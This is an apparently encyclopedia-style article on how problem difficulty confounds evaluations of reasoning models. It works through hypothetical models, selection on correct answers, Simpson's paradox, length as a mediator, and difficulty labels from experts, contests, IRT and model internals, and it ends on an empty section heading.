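# Problem difficulty as a confounder in evaluations of reasoning models

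## How difficulty moves accuracy, token use and reasoning style together

Problem difficulty confounds evaluations of reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A harder problem lowers a model's accuracy, usually increases the number of tokens it writes, and changes its reasoning style. Accuracy, token use and reasoning style are therefore correlated across a set of problems, whether or not any of them affects another. As a result, a comparison of two models, or of long reasoning with short, can reflect differences in which problems each side faced or solved.

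Developers train a reasoning model to produce intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples, and most leading models now work this way. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, and its length in tokens is the model's token use. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and they average a little less than an English word. Nine recent models averaged between 22,000 and 80,000 tokens per problem on HorizonMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of 113 mostly unsolved mathematics problems introduced in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026).

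Besides token use, evaluators report accuracy, the share of problems that a model gets right. If the model attempts each problem several times, a problem's pass rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. Many studies also describe reasoning style, meaning how often a trace shows behaviours such as checking an earlier step, backtracking or changing strategy. Style is harder to measure than accuracy or token use. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) counted ten telltale words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had a second language model label each chunk of a trace as progress or review, and its labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time. Longer traces have room for more of these behaviours,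 so researchers often divide the count by the length to get a behaviour density, such as strategy switches per 1,000 tokens.

### Difficulty as a common cause

A confounder is a cause of two measured things that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. For example, bigger fires draw more fire engines and do more damage, so damage rises with the number of engines even though the engines don't cause it. Problem difficulty can link reasoning tokens to accuracy in much the same way. Feng and colleagues warn that harder questions may need longer traces and more review while also bringing lower accuracy, which is enough to produce a spurious correlation between error and either trace length or the amount of review.

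Difficulty can confound two measurements only if it affects both. It lowers accuracy almost by definition, and its effect on length is large in many models. When Hassid and colleagues sorted competition mathematics problems into thirds by how often a model solved them, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. Difficulty also affects reasoning style. Wang and colleagues found that on HorizonMath, the rate at which each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) switched strategy rose with difficulty. They had already divided by length, so measuring density does not remove the effect of difficulty. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, the density of hypothesis generation rises with both difficulty and trace length, while the density of another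 reasoning process falls with both.

How much difficulty affects response length varies between models. *m2sv* (2026), which tests whether models can match a map to a street-level photograph, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote steadily more as items got harder. Small Qwen models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task wrote nearly the same amount for every item, although the tuning had made them more accurate. If difficulty doesn't affect how much a model writes, it cannot cause a correlation between that model's response length and accuracy.

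### A worked example with two models

Suppose that Model A tries 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, once each. It solves 95 of the easy problems and 30 of the hard ones. It writes 2,000 tokens on every easy problem and 10,000 on every hard one, whether or not its answer is correct, so length is unrelated to correctness within each group.

Across all 200 attempts, length and correctness are strongly correlated, at −0.67. The 125 right answers average (95 × 2,000 + 30 × 10,000) / 125 = 3,920 tokens. The 75 wrong answers average (5 × 2,000 + 70 × 10,000) / 75, or about 9,467 tokens, which is 2.4 times as long. This pattern arises entirely because most right answers belong to easy problems and most wrong answers to hard ones.

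Correlations of that size also occur in real data. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ran two small reasoning models on MATH and found correlations of −0.68 and −0.72 between length and accuracy. Right answers averaged under 3,000 tokens and wrong ones over 6,000. The invented Model A nearly matches those figures even though length and success are unrelated on any given problem. They may still be related in the real data, but the size of the correlations isn't evidence that they are.

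Simpson's paradox is a trend that appears across groups but disappears or reverses within each one. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports an example in which the groups are languages. The correlation between a model's confidence and how far its answer depends on its written reasoning was −0.97 between languages and −0.01 within them. The paper points out that these two results are consistent, because a cause that acts on whole groups should produce a correlation between groups and none between the items inside them. Difficulty is such a cause, with each problem as a group.

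A second hypothetical model, Model B, writes the same amount as Model A on every problem and solves the same 95 easy problems, but it solves 80 of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved, of 100 (2,000 tokens each) | 95 | 95 |
| Hard problems solved, of 100 (10,000 tokens each) | 30 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Mean tokens, all answers | 6,000 | 6,000 |
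| Mean tokens, right answers | 3,920 | 5,657 |
| Mean tokens, wrong answers | 9,467 | 8,400 |

Models A and B use the same number of tokens on each problem, but Model B's answers look 44% longer if an evaluator compares only right answers, and 11% shorter if the evaluator compares only wrong ones. Model B looks wordier only because it solves more hard problems. This effect can even hide a real reduction in token use. If Model B wrote 20% less than Model A on every problem, its right answers would average about 4,526 tokens, still 15% more than Model A's.

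### Selection on correct answers

Averaging token use over only the correct answers creates a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing which cases to analyse by their outcome. Figures from Su and colleagues show this for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. They called a problem easy for a model if the model solved it in all ten attempts. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the MATH problems that were easy for both models and 2,833 on those that were easy for it alone. All of these attempts were correct, so the additional problems that DeepScaleR reliably solves raise the average length of its correct answers and would worsen its score on a leaderboard of tokens per correct answer.

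Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived an exact expression for the distortion. Let C equal 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let X be some measurement of the trace. Then

mean of X among right answers − mean of X among all answers = Cov(X, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and P(C = 1) is the accuracy. They wrote it for a yes-or-no measurement, but the algebra holds for token counts too. For Model A the covariance is −1,300 and the accuracy 0.625, so keeping only right answers takes 2,080 tokens off its true mean of 6,000. For Model B the figures are −300 and 0.875, and the reduction is 343. The weaker model gets the bigger discount. A model that solved everything would get none, since there would be nothing to discard.

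Pan and Pan studied faithfulness, meaning whether a trace reflects the computation that produces the answer. They edited a step in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. In a test of GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, the share of appropriate changes was 7.4 percentage points higher among problems the model had originally answered correctly than among all problems. They then grouped the problems by the number of operations the test could edit, as a proxy for difficulty, and split the covariance between original correctness and appropriate change into between-group and within-group parts. Differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap. The source of the rest is not established, but it could include differences in difficulty that the operation count misses.

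They also identify a way the same filter can mislead at a fixed difficulty. A model may reach a right answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, such as a cue in the question. Right answers that did not rely on a shortcut must mostly have relied on the reasoning, so keeping only right answers creates a link between the two routes that does not exist in the full set of attempts. They detected no shortcut use in their main runs, so those runs do not test this part of the theory.

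Pan and Pan inspected 18 papers and found analyses restricted to correct responses in published work on shortcuts in Putnam competition problems and on the importance of individual reasoning steps. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes the same problem in a test of social bias, where the selection is on whether the model answers rather than on whether it is correct. If retraining changes which questions a model answers, the shares of stereotyped replies among answered questions before and after retraining come from different sets of questions, and careful reporting does not fix that.

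Difficulty can distort comparisons of reasoning style in the same way. If models switch strategies more often on hard problems, a model whose correct answers include more hard problems will show more switching in those answers. A reader may then conclude that switching is why the model succeeds.

An evaluator can correct for this by reporting token use over all attempts, which gives 6,000 for both models in the example, or by comparing the models only on problems that both solved, where their lengths are again equal. The second comparison is fair, but it leaves out at least 50 of the hard problems that Model B solves, so it describes the models on the easier part of the test and not on the part where they differ most.

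### Across problems, within a problem, across models

"Do longer traces go with better answers?" is at least three questions, and the evidence on them points in different directions without any conflict.

An across-problem comparison uses traces from different problems, so difficulty varies along with length. Longer traces are usually less accurate in these comparisons, for the reason Model A illustrates. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models logic puzzles that involve tracking the changing states of several people. Excluding runs that hit the token limit, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones; for GPT-5, the figures were 11,856 tokens for wrong answers and 6,370 for right ones. On HorizonMath, wrong answers were longer for all seven models that Wang and colleagues compared. GPT-5.6 Sol Max averaged 39,900 tokens when wrong and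 18,400 when right.

Kaiser and colleagues describe models' greater token use on wrong answers than on right ones as over-investment in failures, and note that the strongest models show it most. Their data could also reflect how steeply each model's traces lengthen with difficulty. They measured how token use per unit of required work changes as the work grows. The four models with the widest gaps in token use between wrong and right answers (GPT-5, o3, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are also the four whose traces come closest to lengthening in proportion to the work. Models with no gap lengthen their traces much less. A steeper rise in length with difficulty would widen the gap whether or not failing makes a model write more.

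The negative relationship between trace length and accuracy also depends on the model failing more often on harder problems. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted traces on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% in its best tenth to 44.4% in the longest, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest. The paper interprets long DeepSeek-R1 traces as a sign that the model is struggling. The longest tenth probably also contains many of the hardest problems, and a model that solves nearly all of those will have similar accuracy at every trace length, however it reasons.

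The correlation between length and accuracy across problems is sometimes positive. *KAIO* (2025), a set of challenging Korean questions, found no detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers for most models, but GPT-5's right answers averaged 8,807 tokens and its wrong ones 5,532. GPT-5's wrong answers are therefore 86% longer than its right ones on the logic puzzles but 37% shorter on the Korean questions. The most likely reason is that length stops rising once problems are far enough beyond the model's abilities. On HorizonMath, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens on problems that people have already solved and 54,800 on those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. Wang and colleagues suggest that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on the hardest problems. Whether the correlation is positive or negative therefore depends partly on how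 hard the benchmark's problems are for the model.

A within-problem comparison takes several attempts by one model at the same problem. This holds difficulty constant, so the attempts differ only because of chance in generating the text. One attempt may find a good approach early, another may follow a wrong approach and need more text to recover, and a third may stop before it has done the work. Wrong approaches make long attempts less accurate and early stops make short attempts less accurate, so accuracy can rise with length, fall with it, or rise and then fall. When Hassid and colleagues drew 20 answers per question, Nvidia's model was right 63.4% of the time on mathematics if they kept the shortest answer and 28.9% if they kept the longest. Su and colleagues ranked ten attempts per question by length and found that accuracy tended to rise with length at first and then fall. The DeepSeek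 model was most accurate on its fourth-shortest attempts at simple word problems and its second-shortest attempts at MATH problems.

Difficulty still matters in these within-problem comparisons, because it affects how much accuracy varies with length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) standardised length within each question and found that accuracy barely varied with it on questions that were easy or far too hard for the model. On questions that the model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the usual length of a correct answer. Averages over a whole benchmark mix these cases. Within-problem comparisons are also still observational. An early mistake can make an attempt both long and wrong, and shortening the trace would then leave the mistake in place.

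Comparisons across models keep the problems the same while training and size vary. Kuleshov, Kompanets and colleagues (2025), in *DOoM*, tested 26 models on Russian mathematics and physics problems and found a correlation of 0.71 between total tokens and score. They read it as evidence that more extensive reasoning is critical to success. But their list pools reasoning models with ordinary ones, which write less and score lower. For the twelve reasoning models alone, the figures in their table give a correlation of only about 0.3. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.675 with 672,000 tokens, while Alibaba's QwQ 32B scored 0.530 with 2.1 million. *GardenBench* (2026), a lightweight daily evaluation, likewise found little advantage in writing more tokens. Command A+ wrote over 10,000 tokens on average, by far the most, and had an accuracy of 47%, while Claude Fable 5 matched Kimi K2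 with under a third of the tokens.

The worked example shows all of these signs at once if we add Model C, an ordinary language model that writes 500 tokens on every problem and solves 60 easy problems and 5 hard ones. Across the three models, more tokens now go with higher accuracy. Across problems, within Model A or Model B, more tokens go with lower accuracy. Within a single problem, token count and accuracy are unrelated. Errors arise when someone takes the sign from one comparison and acts on it in another, for instance by capping the length of traces because wrong answers tend to be long.

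### Length as a mediator

Adjusting for difficulty, by comparing problems of similar difficulty or including difficulty in a regression, works when the question is whether longer reasoning helps. But if the question is what effect difficulty has, adjusting for length can give the wrong answer, because length may be a mediator, a step through which difficulty has its effect. Hard problems call for long traces, in which errors can accumulate or the model can reach its token limit. Su and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses might themselves introduce errors and make a question look harder than it is.

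If traces that hit a length limit account for 20 of the 65 points of accuracy that Model A loses between easy and hard problems, an analyst who compares the problems at equal length would find a loss of 45 points. That figure correctly measures the effect of difficulty apart from its effect on length, but it underestimates the total effect.

Kaiser and colleagues limited each run to 32,768 tokens, including the question and the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 77% of its runs within the limit and got 97% of those right, while GPT-5 finished 98% and got 95% of those right. But over all runs, Gemini was right in 75% and GPT-5 in 92%. Nearly all of Gemini's failures were unfinished runs, so excluding those runs removes most of the evidence that it failed. Whether to count them depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure how well the model reasons with enough tokens or how well it performs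 under that limit.

Adjusting for length can reverse the sign of a correlation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) correlated problem difficulty with directness, a geometric measure of a model's reasoning. On programming problems from the Codeforces competition site, the median correlation across six reasoning models was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after. On MATH, the corrected median was close to zero. The correction addresses the reasonable objection that raw directness mostly tracked the length of the traces. However, the corrected correlation does not measure the overall change in directness as problems get harder, because part of that change comes from traces getting longer.

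Matching on length is also difficult in practice. In the worked example, no easy problem takes 10,000 tokens and no hard one takes 2,000, so there are no pairs of equal length to compare, and a regression on both difficulty and length cannot separate their effects. Real data usually have some overlap, but matching then compares unusual attempts. A very long trace on an easy problem often comes from an attempt that went wrong, and a very short trace on a hard problem may come from a guess or a lucky insight.

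### Leftover difficulty inside broad levels

Evaluators can adjust only for the difficulty they have recorded. Most use labels that sort problems into a few levels of difficulty, based on information from people, the problem's structure or model results. Problems at the same level still differ in difficulty, so adjusting for the label doesn't remove all of difficulty's effect.

Model A's 100 hard problems could themselves differ in difficulty. If it solves half of the first 50, using 8,000 tokens on each, and a tenth of the other 50, using 12,000 tokens on each, its averages for the hard level are still 30% accuracy and 10,000 tokens. Length is still unrelated to correctness within each group of 50, but across the whole hard level right answers now average 8,667 tokens and wrong ones 10,571. An evaluator who split the test only into easy and hard would therefore be mistaken to rule out difficulty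 as the reason wrong answers were longer within the hard level.

*Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that, among logic problems with similar numbers of premises, accuracy fell steadily as a finer measure of logical complexity rose. A study that controlled for difficulty using only the number of premises, a natural measure, would miss this variation, which could still make accuracy and trace length change together.

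The same doubt applies to comparisons within the difficulty thirds that Hassid and colleagues used. In the hardest third of the mathematics problems, DeepSeek's full-size R1 averaged 23,000 tokens when right and 31,700 when wrong. That third can include both problems the model never solved and problems it solved fairly often, and the right answers come disproportionately from the problems it solved more often. Their comparison of the shortest and longest answers to the *same* question avoids this flaw, so it is much stronger evidence that shorter attempts are more often right.

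HorizonMath shows that even the direction of the error is hard to predict. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three of the ten problems on the lowest level and none above it. Its correct answers averaged 24,700 tokens, while its wrong answers averaged 63,000 across the whole benchmark and 79,100 on the lowest level alone, so holding the level constant widens the gap. Failing at a problem may lengthen the model's reasoning, or the three problems it solved may have been the easiest of the ten. One attempt per problem is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Finer levels would help up to a point, but each would contain fewer problems and give a noisier estimate. If a level contained a single problem, only repeated attempts at it could show whether length and correctness are related.

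## Where difficulty labels come from and how far they agree

A difficulty label is any rating of how hard a problem is, and the choice of label influences how much of difficulty's effect an evaluator can remove. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing labels by whether they come from people or language models, and by whether they record a judgement about the problem or the results of attempts to solve it. Structural measures, such as the number of conditions in a logic puzzle, fit this scheme less well because they require neither a judgement nor an attempt.

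| Label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grade | How hard a specialist expects the problem to be | Mixes hard ideas with long work |
| Contest rating | Which contestants solved the problem | Depends on who enters the contest |
| Human solving time | How long people took | Makes long routine work look hard |
| Structural size | The number of parts or steps | A large problem can be easy |
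| Language model's rating | How hard the problem looks to a model that reads it | Another model may struggle with different problems |
| Pass rate | How often one or more models solved the problem | Depends on those models and on chance |
| IRT estimate | The same results, fitted with a statistical model | Depends on those models and on the fitted curve |

### Labels from people and from structure

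An expert grade often combines several kinds of difficulty. For *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of 769 questions on quantum science, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues had three researchers grade each question from 1 to 5 and took the median. Level 4 covers both problems that take some thought to solve and problems with an obvious solution that takes many tedious steps. Within this level, a reasoning model may need a long trace for a tedious problem that it nearly always gets right, and may fail a problem that needs an insight after writing a much shorter trace.

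Mathematics benchmarks mostly take their difficulty labels from competitions. MATH has five levels, and HARP, another set of competition problems, also comes with difficulty levels. Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad problems, has a scale from 1 to 10 with steps as small as a quarter of a point. According to Ballon and colleagues, its scores come from expert ratings on the Art of Problem Solving forum where those exist for a competition, and otherwise from GPT-4o, which was shown the forum's ratings as examples. Ballon and colleagues still count the scores as human labels, although a language model assigned some of them.

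Contest ratings are based on contestants' results. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) includes such labels for programming problems from Codeforces and questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are for secondary-school students. The Codeforces labels use Glicko-2, a rating system designed for chess. They reflect the performance of people who have trained for the contests and work under time limits. For some other subsets, including the school word problems of GSM8K, *Easy2Hard-Bench* bases its labels on language models' results from a public leaderboard. Two labels from the same collection can therefore measure difficulty for different populations.

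Solving time measures effort, so it is closer to token use than to accuracy. A long routine calculation can take many minutes even if almost everyone gets it right. Averaging times over only successful solvers also introduces the selection effect that distorts token counts, because people who solve a hard problem tend to be more able.

An advantage of structural size is that evaluators know it before anyone attempts the problem. In a satisfiability puzzle, the solver must decide whether a set of conditions, called clauses, can all hold at once. The usual difficulty label is the number of clauses, and more clauses generally mean more to check. But a puzzle with 40 clauses is easy if two of them plainly contradict each other.

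### Ratings by language models

A language model can also rate a problem's difficulty by reading it. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched the site's 37.75% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. A conventional classifier trained on numerical and textual features of the problems reached 86%.

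Ballon and colleagues got much better agreement by asking models to compare problems. They showed OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two problems at a time, told them not to solve either, and asked which was harder. They turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players from match results. Comparing every pair of their 1,876 Omni-MATH algebra problems would have taken 1.76 million comparisons, but 36 per problem gave nearly the same ranking as 200. The scores correlated with the Omni-MATH labels at 0.80 or more.

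These two results conflict less than they seem to. Tabib and Deedar counted exact matches, so a model that rated every problem one level too easy would do badly even if it ordered them sensibly, whereas such a shift would not affect a correlation. Some of the Omni-MATH labels also came from GPT-4o, so part of the 0.80 may be agreement between language models. A model's ratings also need not predict its own failures, since the problems that o3 and Gemini got wrong were not necessarily the ones they had ranked hardest.

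Human judgement may not be a better standard. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) found that methods based on language models were better than three professors at predicting what share of students would answer true-or-false exam questions correctly. The greater concern for evaluations of reasoning models, raised in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026), is that a judge model's difficulty rating may not match how hard the problem is for the model that has to solve it.

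### The Rasch model

Labels based on performance avoid that concern if they come from the right models. The simplest is the pass rate. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of problems together, from right and wrong answers. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker *j* an ability θ*ⱼ* and each problem *i* a difficulty *bᵢ*, and sets

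P(*j* solves *i*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ⱼ* − *bᵢ*)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is a convention, and adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged.

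Fitting a Rasch model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. This gives no finite difficulty for a problem that is never solved, because a higher difficulty always fits a little better. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* fitted the Rasch model to repeated attempts by 32 models, and 43 of the 500 programming problems and 30 of the 500 MATH problems were never solved. The difficulty of those problems had to be set by convention, and the data cannot show which of them is hardest.

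### What IRT adds to pass rates

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that a problem's difficulty should depend on the capability of the models that fail it as well as on its average failure rate. They estimated difficulty on 25 benchmarks by fitting the Rasch model. They ran the same 12 models on every problem, except in the agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task over many steps.

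With complete data of that kind, the Rasch model ignores which models failed. Suppose every model makes *n* attempts at every problem, and let *kᵢ* be the total number of successes on problem *i*. At the best-fitting values,

*n* × (sum over all models *j* of P(*j* solves *i*)) = *kᵢ*.

In other words, the expected number of successes equals the observed number. This sum uses the same abilities for every problem, and raising *bᵢ* lowers every term. A problem with fewer successes must therefore have a higher difficulty, and problems with the same number of successes must have the same difficulty, so the Rasch model ranks problems exactly as their pass rates do.

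Suppose only the strongest of 12 models solves one problem and only the weakest solves another. The argument from capability implies that these problems should get different difficulties. Under the Rasch model, they get the same difficulty, and the weakest model's success is an unlikely chance event.

The Rasch model changes the distances between problems. For a group of equally able models, a rise in pass rate from 50% to 73% covers about the same distance on the Rasch scale as a rise from 90% to 96%. These distances matter to Sun and colleagues, who measure how evenly a benchmark covers the range of difficulty and how wide its gaps are. But the distances depend on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve. A study that sorts problems into easy, medium and hard thirds gains nothing from the Rasch model, because it uses only the order of the problems.

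IRT has a clearer advantage when models attempt different problems. Suppose a model of ability 2 solves problem P in 73% of its attempts, a model of ability −1 solves problem Q in 50% of its attempts, and neither tries the other's problem. Q is harder by pass rate, but the Rasch model puts P at difficulty 1 and Q at −1 because the model that attempted P is much stronger. To estimate the two abilities on the same scale, the evaluator needs results on other problems that both models tried, or that connect them through a chain of other models. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge conversations, uses Bradley–Terry ratings partly because they can be estimated when some results are missing. Bradley–Terry has the same formula as Rasch when each "match" is between a model and a problem.

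IRT also puts ability and difficulty on a common scale, so an evaluator can predict how a model will do on a problem it has not tried. Richer versions can take into account which models failed. The two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a discrimination parameter, which is large for problems that sharply separate strong models from weak ones. Terms for lucky guesses have a similar effect. In practice the ranking may hardly change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, the one- and two-parameter rankings correlated at 0.99 for programming, 0.97 for mathematics and 0.94 for satisfiability puzzles. *RankLLM* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one alternative to IRT, which estimates question difficulty and model competence together.

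No version of IRT distinguishes hard problems from faulty ones. If the answer key is wrong, capable models will fail the problem and its estimated difficulty will be high. *RankJudge* leaves its hardest items out of the published test because a human audit found the most labelling errors among them.

### How well the labels agree

The 32-model study compared its Rasch difficulties with the problems' existing labels. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two scales put the problems in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH levels and 0.56 with clause counts. The labels therefore carry information about which problems are hard for models. But if both scales are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.55 means that two randomly chosen problems are in the same order on both scales only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

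The coarseness of the MATH levels can alone explain very little of the moderate agreement, although *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* cites it as a partial cause. If the five levels were equally large and every problem were harder than all those in lower levels, the rank correlation would still be 0.98. Most of the shortfall must come from problems that models and graders rank differently, along with noise in the estimates.

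MATH levels account for about 18% of the variation in the models' difficulty ranking, and Codeforces ratings account for about 30% (both figures are squared correlations). A study that adjusts for either label therefore fails to adjust for most of the variation in how difficult the problems are for these models.

A label based on reasoning steps predicted accuracy less well on financial regulation. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial rules. Easy questions needed one step, medium ones needed several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones needed several documents or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 79.4% on easy questions to 90.6% on hard ones.

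With only 64 hard questions, each model's figure is uncertain by several points, so an irregular pattern for one model means little. Accuracy averaged across the twelve models is more informative, and it was 80.1% on easy questions, 80.2% on medium ones and 80.1% on hard ones. Pall suggests that the hard questions often state their cues openly, while medium ones can depend on a single subtle clause. Scoring may also have hidden some real differences, because the main analysis matched answers against a reference text and sometimes rejected correct answers for their format. Pall attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline, the steepest of the three, to this scoring.

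*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a meta-analysis of 890 results on scoring children's short written answers. It judged how hard each set of answers was for human experts to score by how well the experts agreed with each other. This difficulty had no detectable effect on how well language models scored the set, and some of the sets that were easiest for people were among the hardest for models. However, all 890 results concern the same ten questions, a small number for detecting a relationship between difficulty for humans and difficulty for models.

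Difficulty labels based on model results should also stay much the same when the models change. The 32-model study refitted its difficulties after leaving out one model at a time, and the rankings barely changed. That is a weak test, since each refit keeps 31 of the 32 models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, splitting 17 models at random into two halves and estimating difficulty separately from each. The two sets correlated at about 0.79, so a difficulty estimate from eight or nine models still depends a good deal on chance.

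### Difficulty in a model's internal states

Some researchers try to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, before the model answers. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) recorded the activations of 60 models after each model had processed a problem. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the problem's difficulty label. The best rank correlation was 0.88 on AMC problems, whose labels come from students' results, and 0.58 on GSM8K, whose labels come from the results of other language models.

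Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models. But the two kinds of label came from different sets of problems, so the comparison is confounded. GSM8K's word problems may be too similar in difficulty for any probe to rank them well.

A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed that flaw by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for students' difficulty and only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own pass rate, so the gap appears even when the problems are the same. It may still partly reflect the quality of the labels, because each human label is based on large numbers of students, while the pass rates of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B came from five attempts per problem. A strong model also solves many problems every time, which leaves less variation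 in its pass rates to predict.

Much of a question's difficulty for humans can be predicted from its wording. A simple predictor that used only the words in the question, without any language model, scored 0.72 to 0.74 at predicting difficulty for students. A probe that predicts human labels well may therefore be detecting signs of an advanced topic rather than signs that the model will struggle.

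Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that human and model difficulty agreed less as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The correlation between students' difficulty and the difficulty that a probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to 0.45 at high effort. Some of that fall could come from the probe, which also got worse at predicting the model's pass rate. But at every effort level the probe predicted the model's failures better than students' difficulty did, which supports the view that human labels miss part of what makes problems hard for this model. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) also estimates difficulty from the internal states of the model that will answer, and reports classifying easy and hard questions accurately on six datasets.

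### Circular labels

A difficulty label computed from models' results cannot explain those same results. Cong and colleagues used the performance of 17 models to estimate how hard each student answer was to grade, sorted the answers into fifths by that estimate, and reported that the models' accuracy fell from the easiest fifth to the hardest. Average accuracy had to fall, because the models' errors determined which answers were in the hardest fifth. How the decline differs between models is more informative, and that comparison was the main purpose of their analysis.

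Chance alone can produce a steep decline in accuracy from "easy" to "hard" questions. If 17 models answered every question by tossing a coin, no question would be harder than any other, but some would get more right answers by luck. An evaluator who sorted the questions into fifths by number of right answers would find an average accuracy of about 67% in the "easiest" fifth and 33% in the "hardest". IRT would not help, since it would rank the questions in the same order.

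Circular labels can also distort the apparent relationship between difficulty and token use. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem and writes 6,000 tokens when right and 10,000 when wrong. With four attempts each, a problem it happens to solve three times averages 7,000 tokens, and one it solves once averages 9,000. An evaluator who grades difficulty by those four attempts would conclude that the model writes more on harder problems, although all the problems are equally hard.

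Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping the data used to label difficulty separate from the data under study. They can estimate difficulty from other models' results, or use half of a model's attempts to estimate difficulty and the other half to measure accuracy and length. In the coin-tossing example, accuracy on new attempts would be 50% in every fifth of the problems.

### Hard for which model?

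Basing difficulty labels on other models' results avoids circularity but requires choosing which models to use. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that answer it incorrectly, and stresses that the result depends on the group. A weak group may fail every problem in the harder half of a test, in which case the label cannot separate problems that a stronger model solves easily from those it cannot solve.

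The problems that are hard also differ from model to model. Two models might each fail 30 problems out of 100 but have only 15 of those failures in common, so comparing each model's token use on its own hard problems would mean using two lists that only half overlap. Using one model's list for both biases the comparison against that model. If two equally good models each have a 50% chance on every problem, then on the problems the first model failed, its recorded accuracy is 0% and the other's is about 50%. A fair comparison needs a single list chosen without using either model's recorded results.

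Difficulty also depends on how success is defined. If a model solves a problem in 20% of single attempts, and attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving the problem at least once in five attempts. The problem can therefore be hard by the first standard and fairly easy by the second. Changing a model's reasoning effort can also change which problems are hard for it.

For the narrower question of whether a model's long traces are less often correct, the ideal label is the model's own true pass rate on each problem. Among problems with exactly the same pass rate, each has the same proportion of right answers, so differences between problems cannot create a link between length and correctness. But nobody can observe the true pass rate, only estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, it will get four attempts all right or all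 wrong one time in eight, which would place a middling problem among the easiest or the hardest.

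## Accuracy and token use compared across difficulty levels

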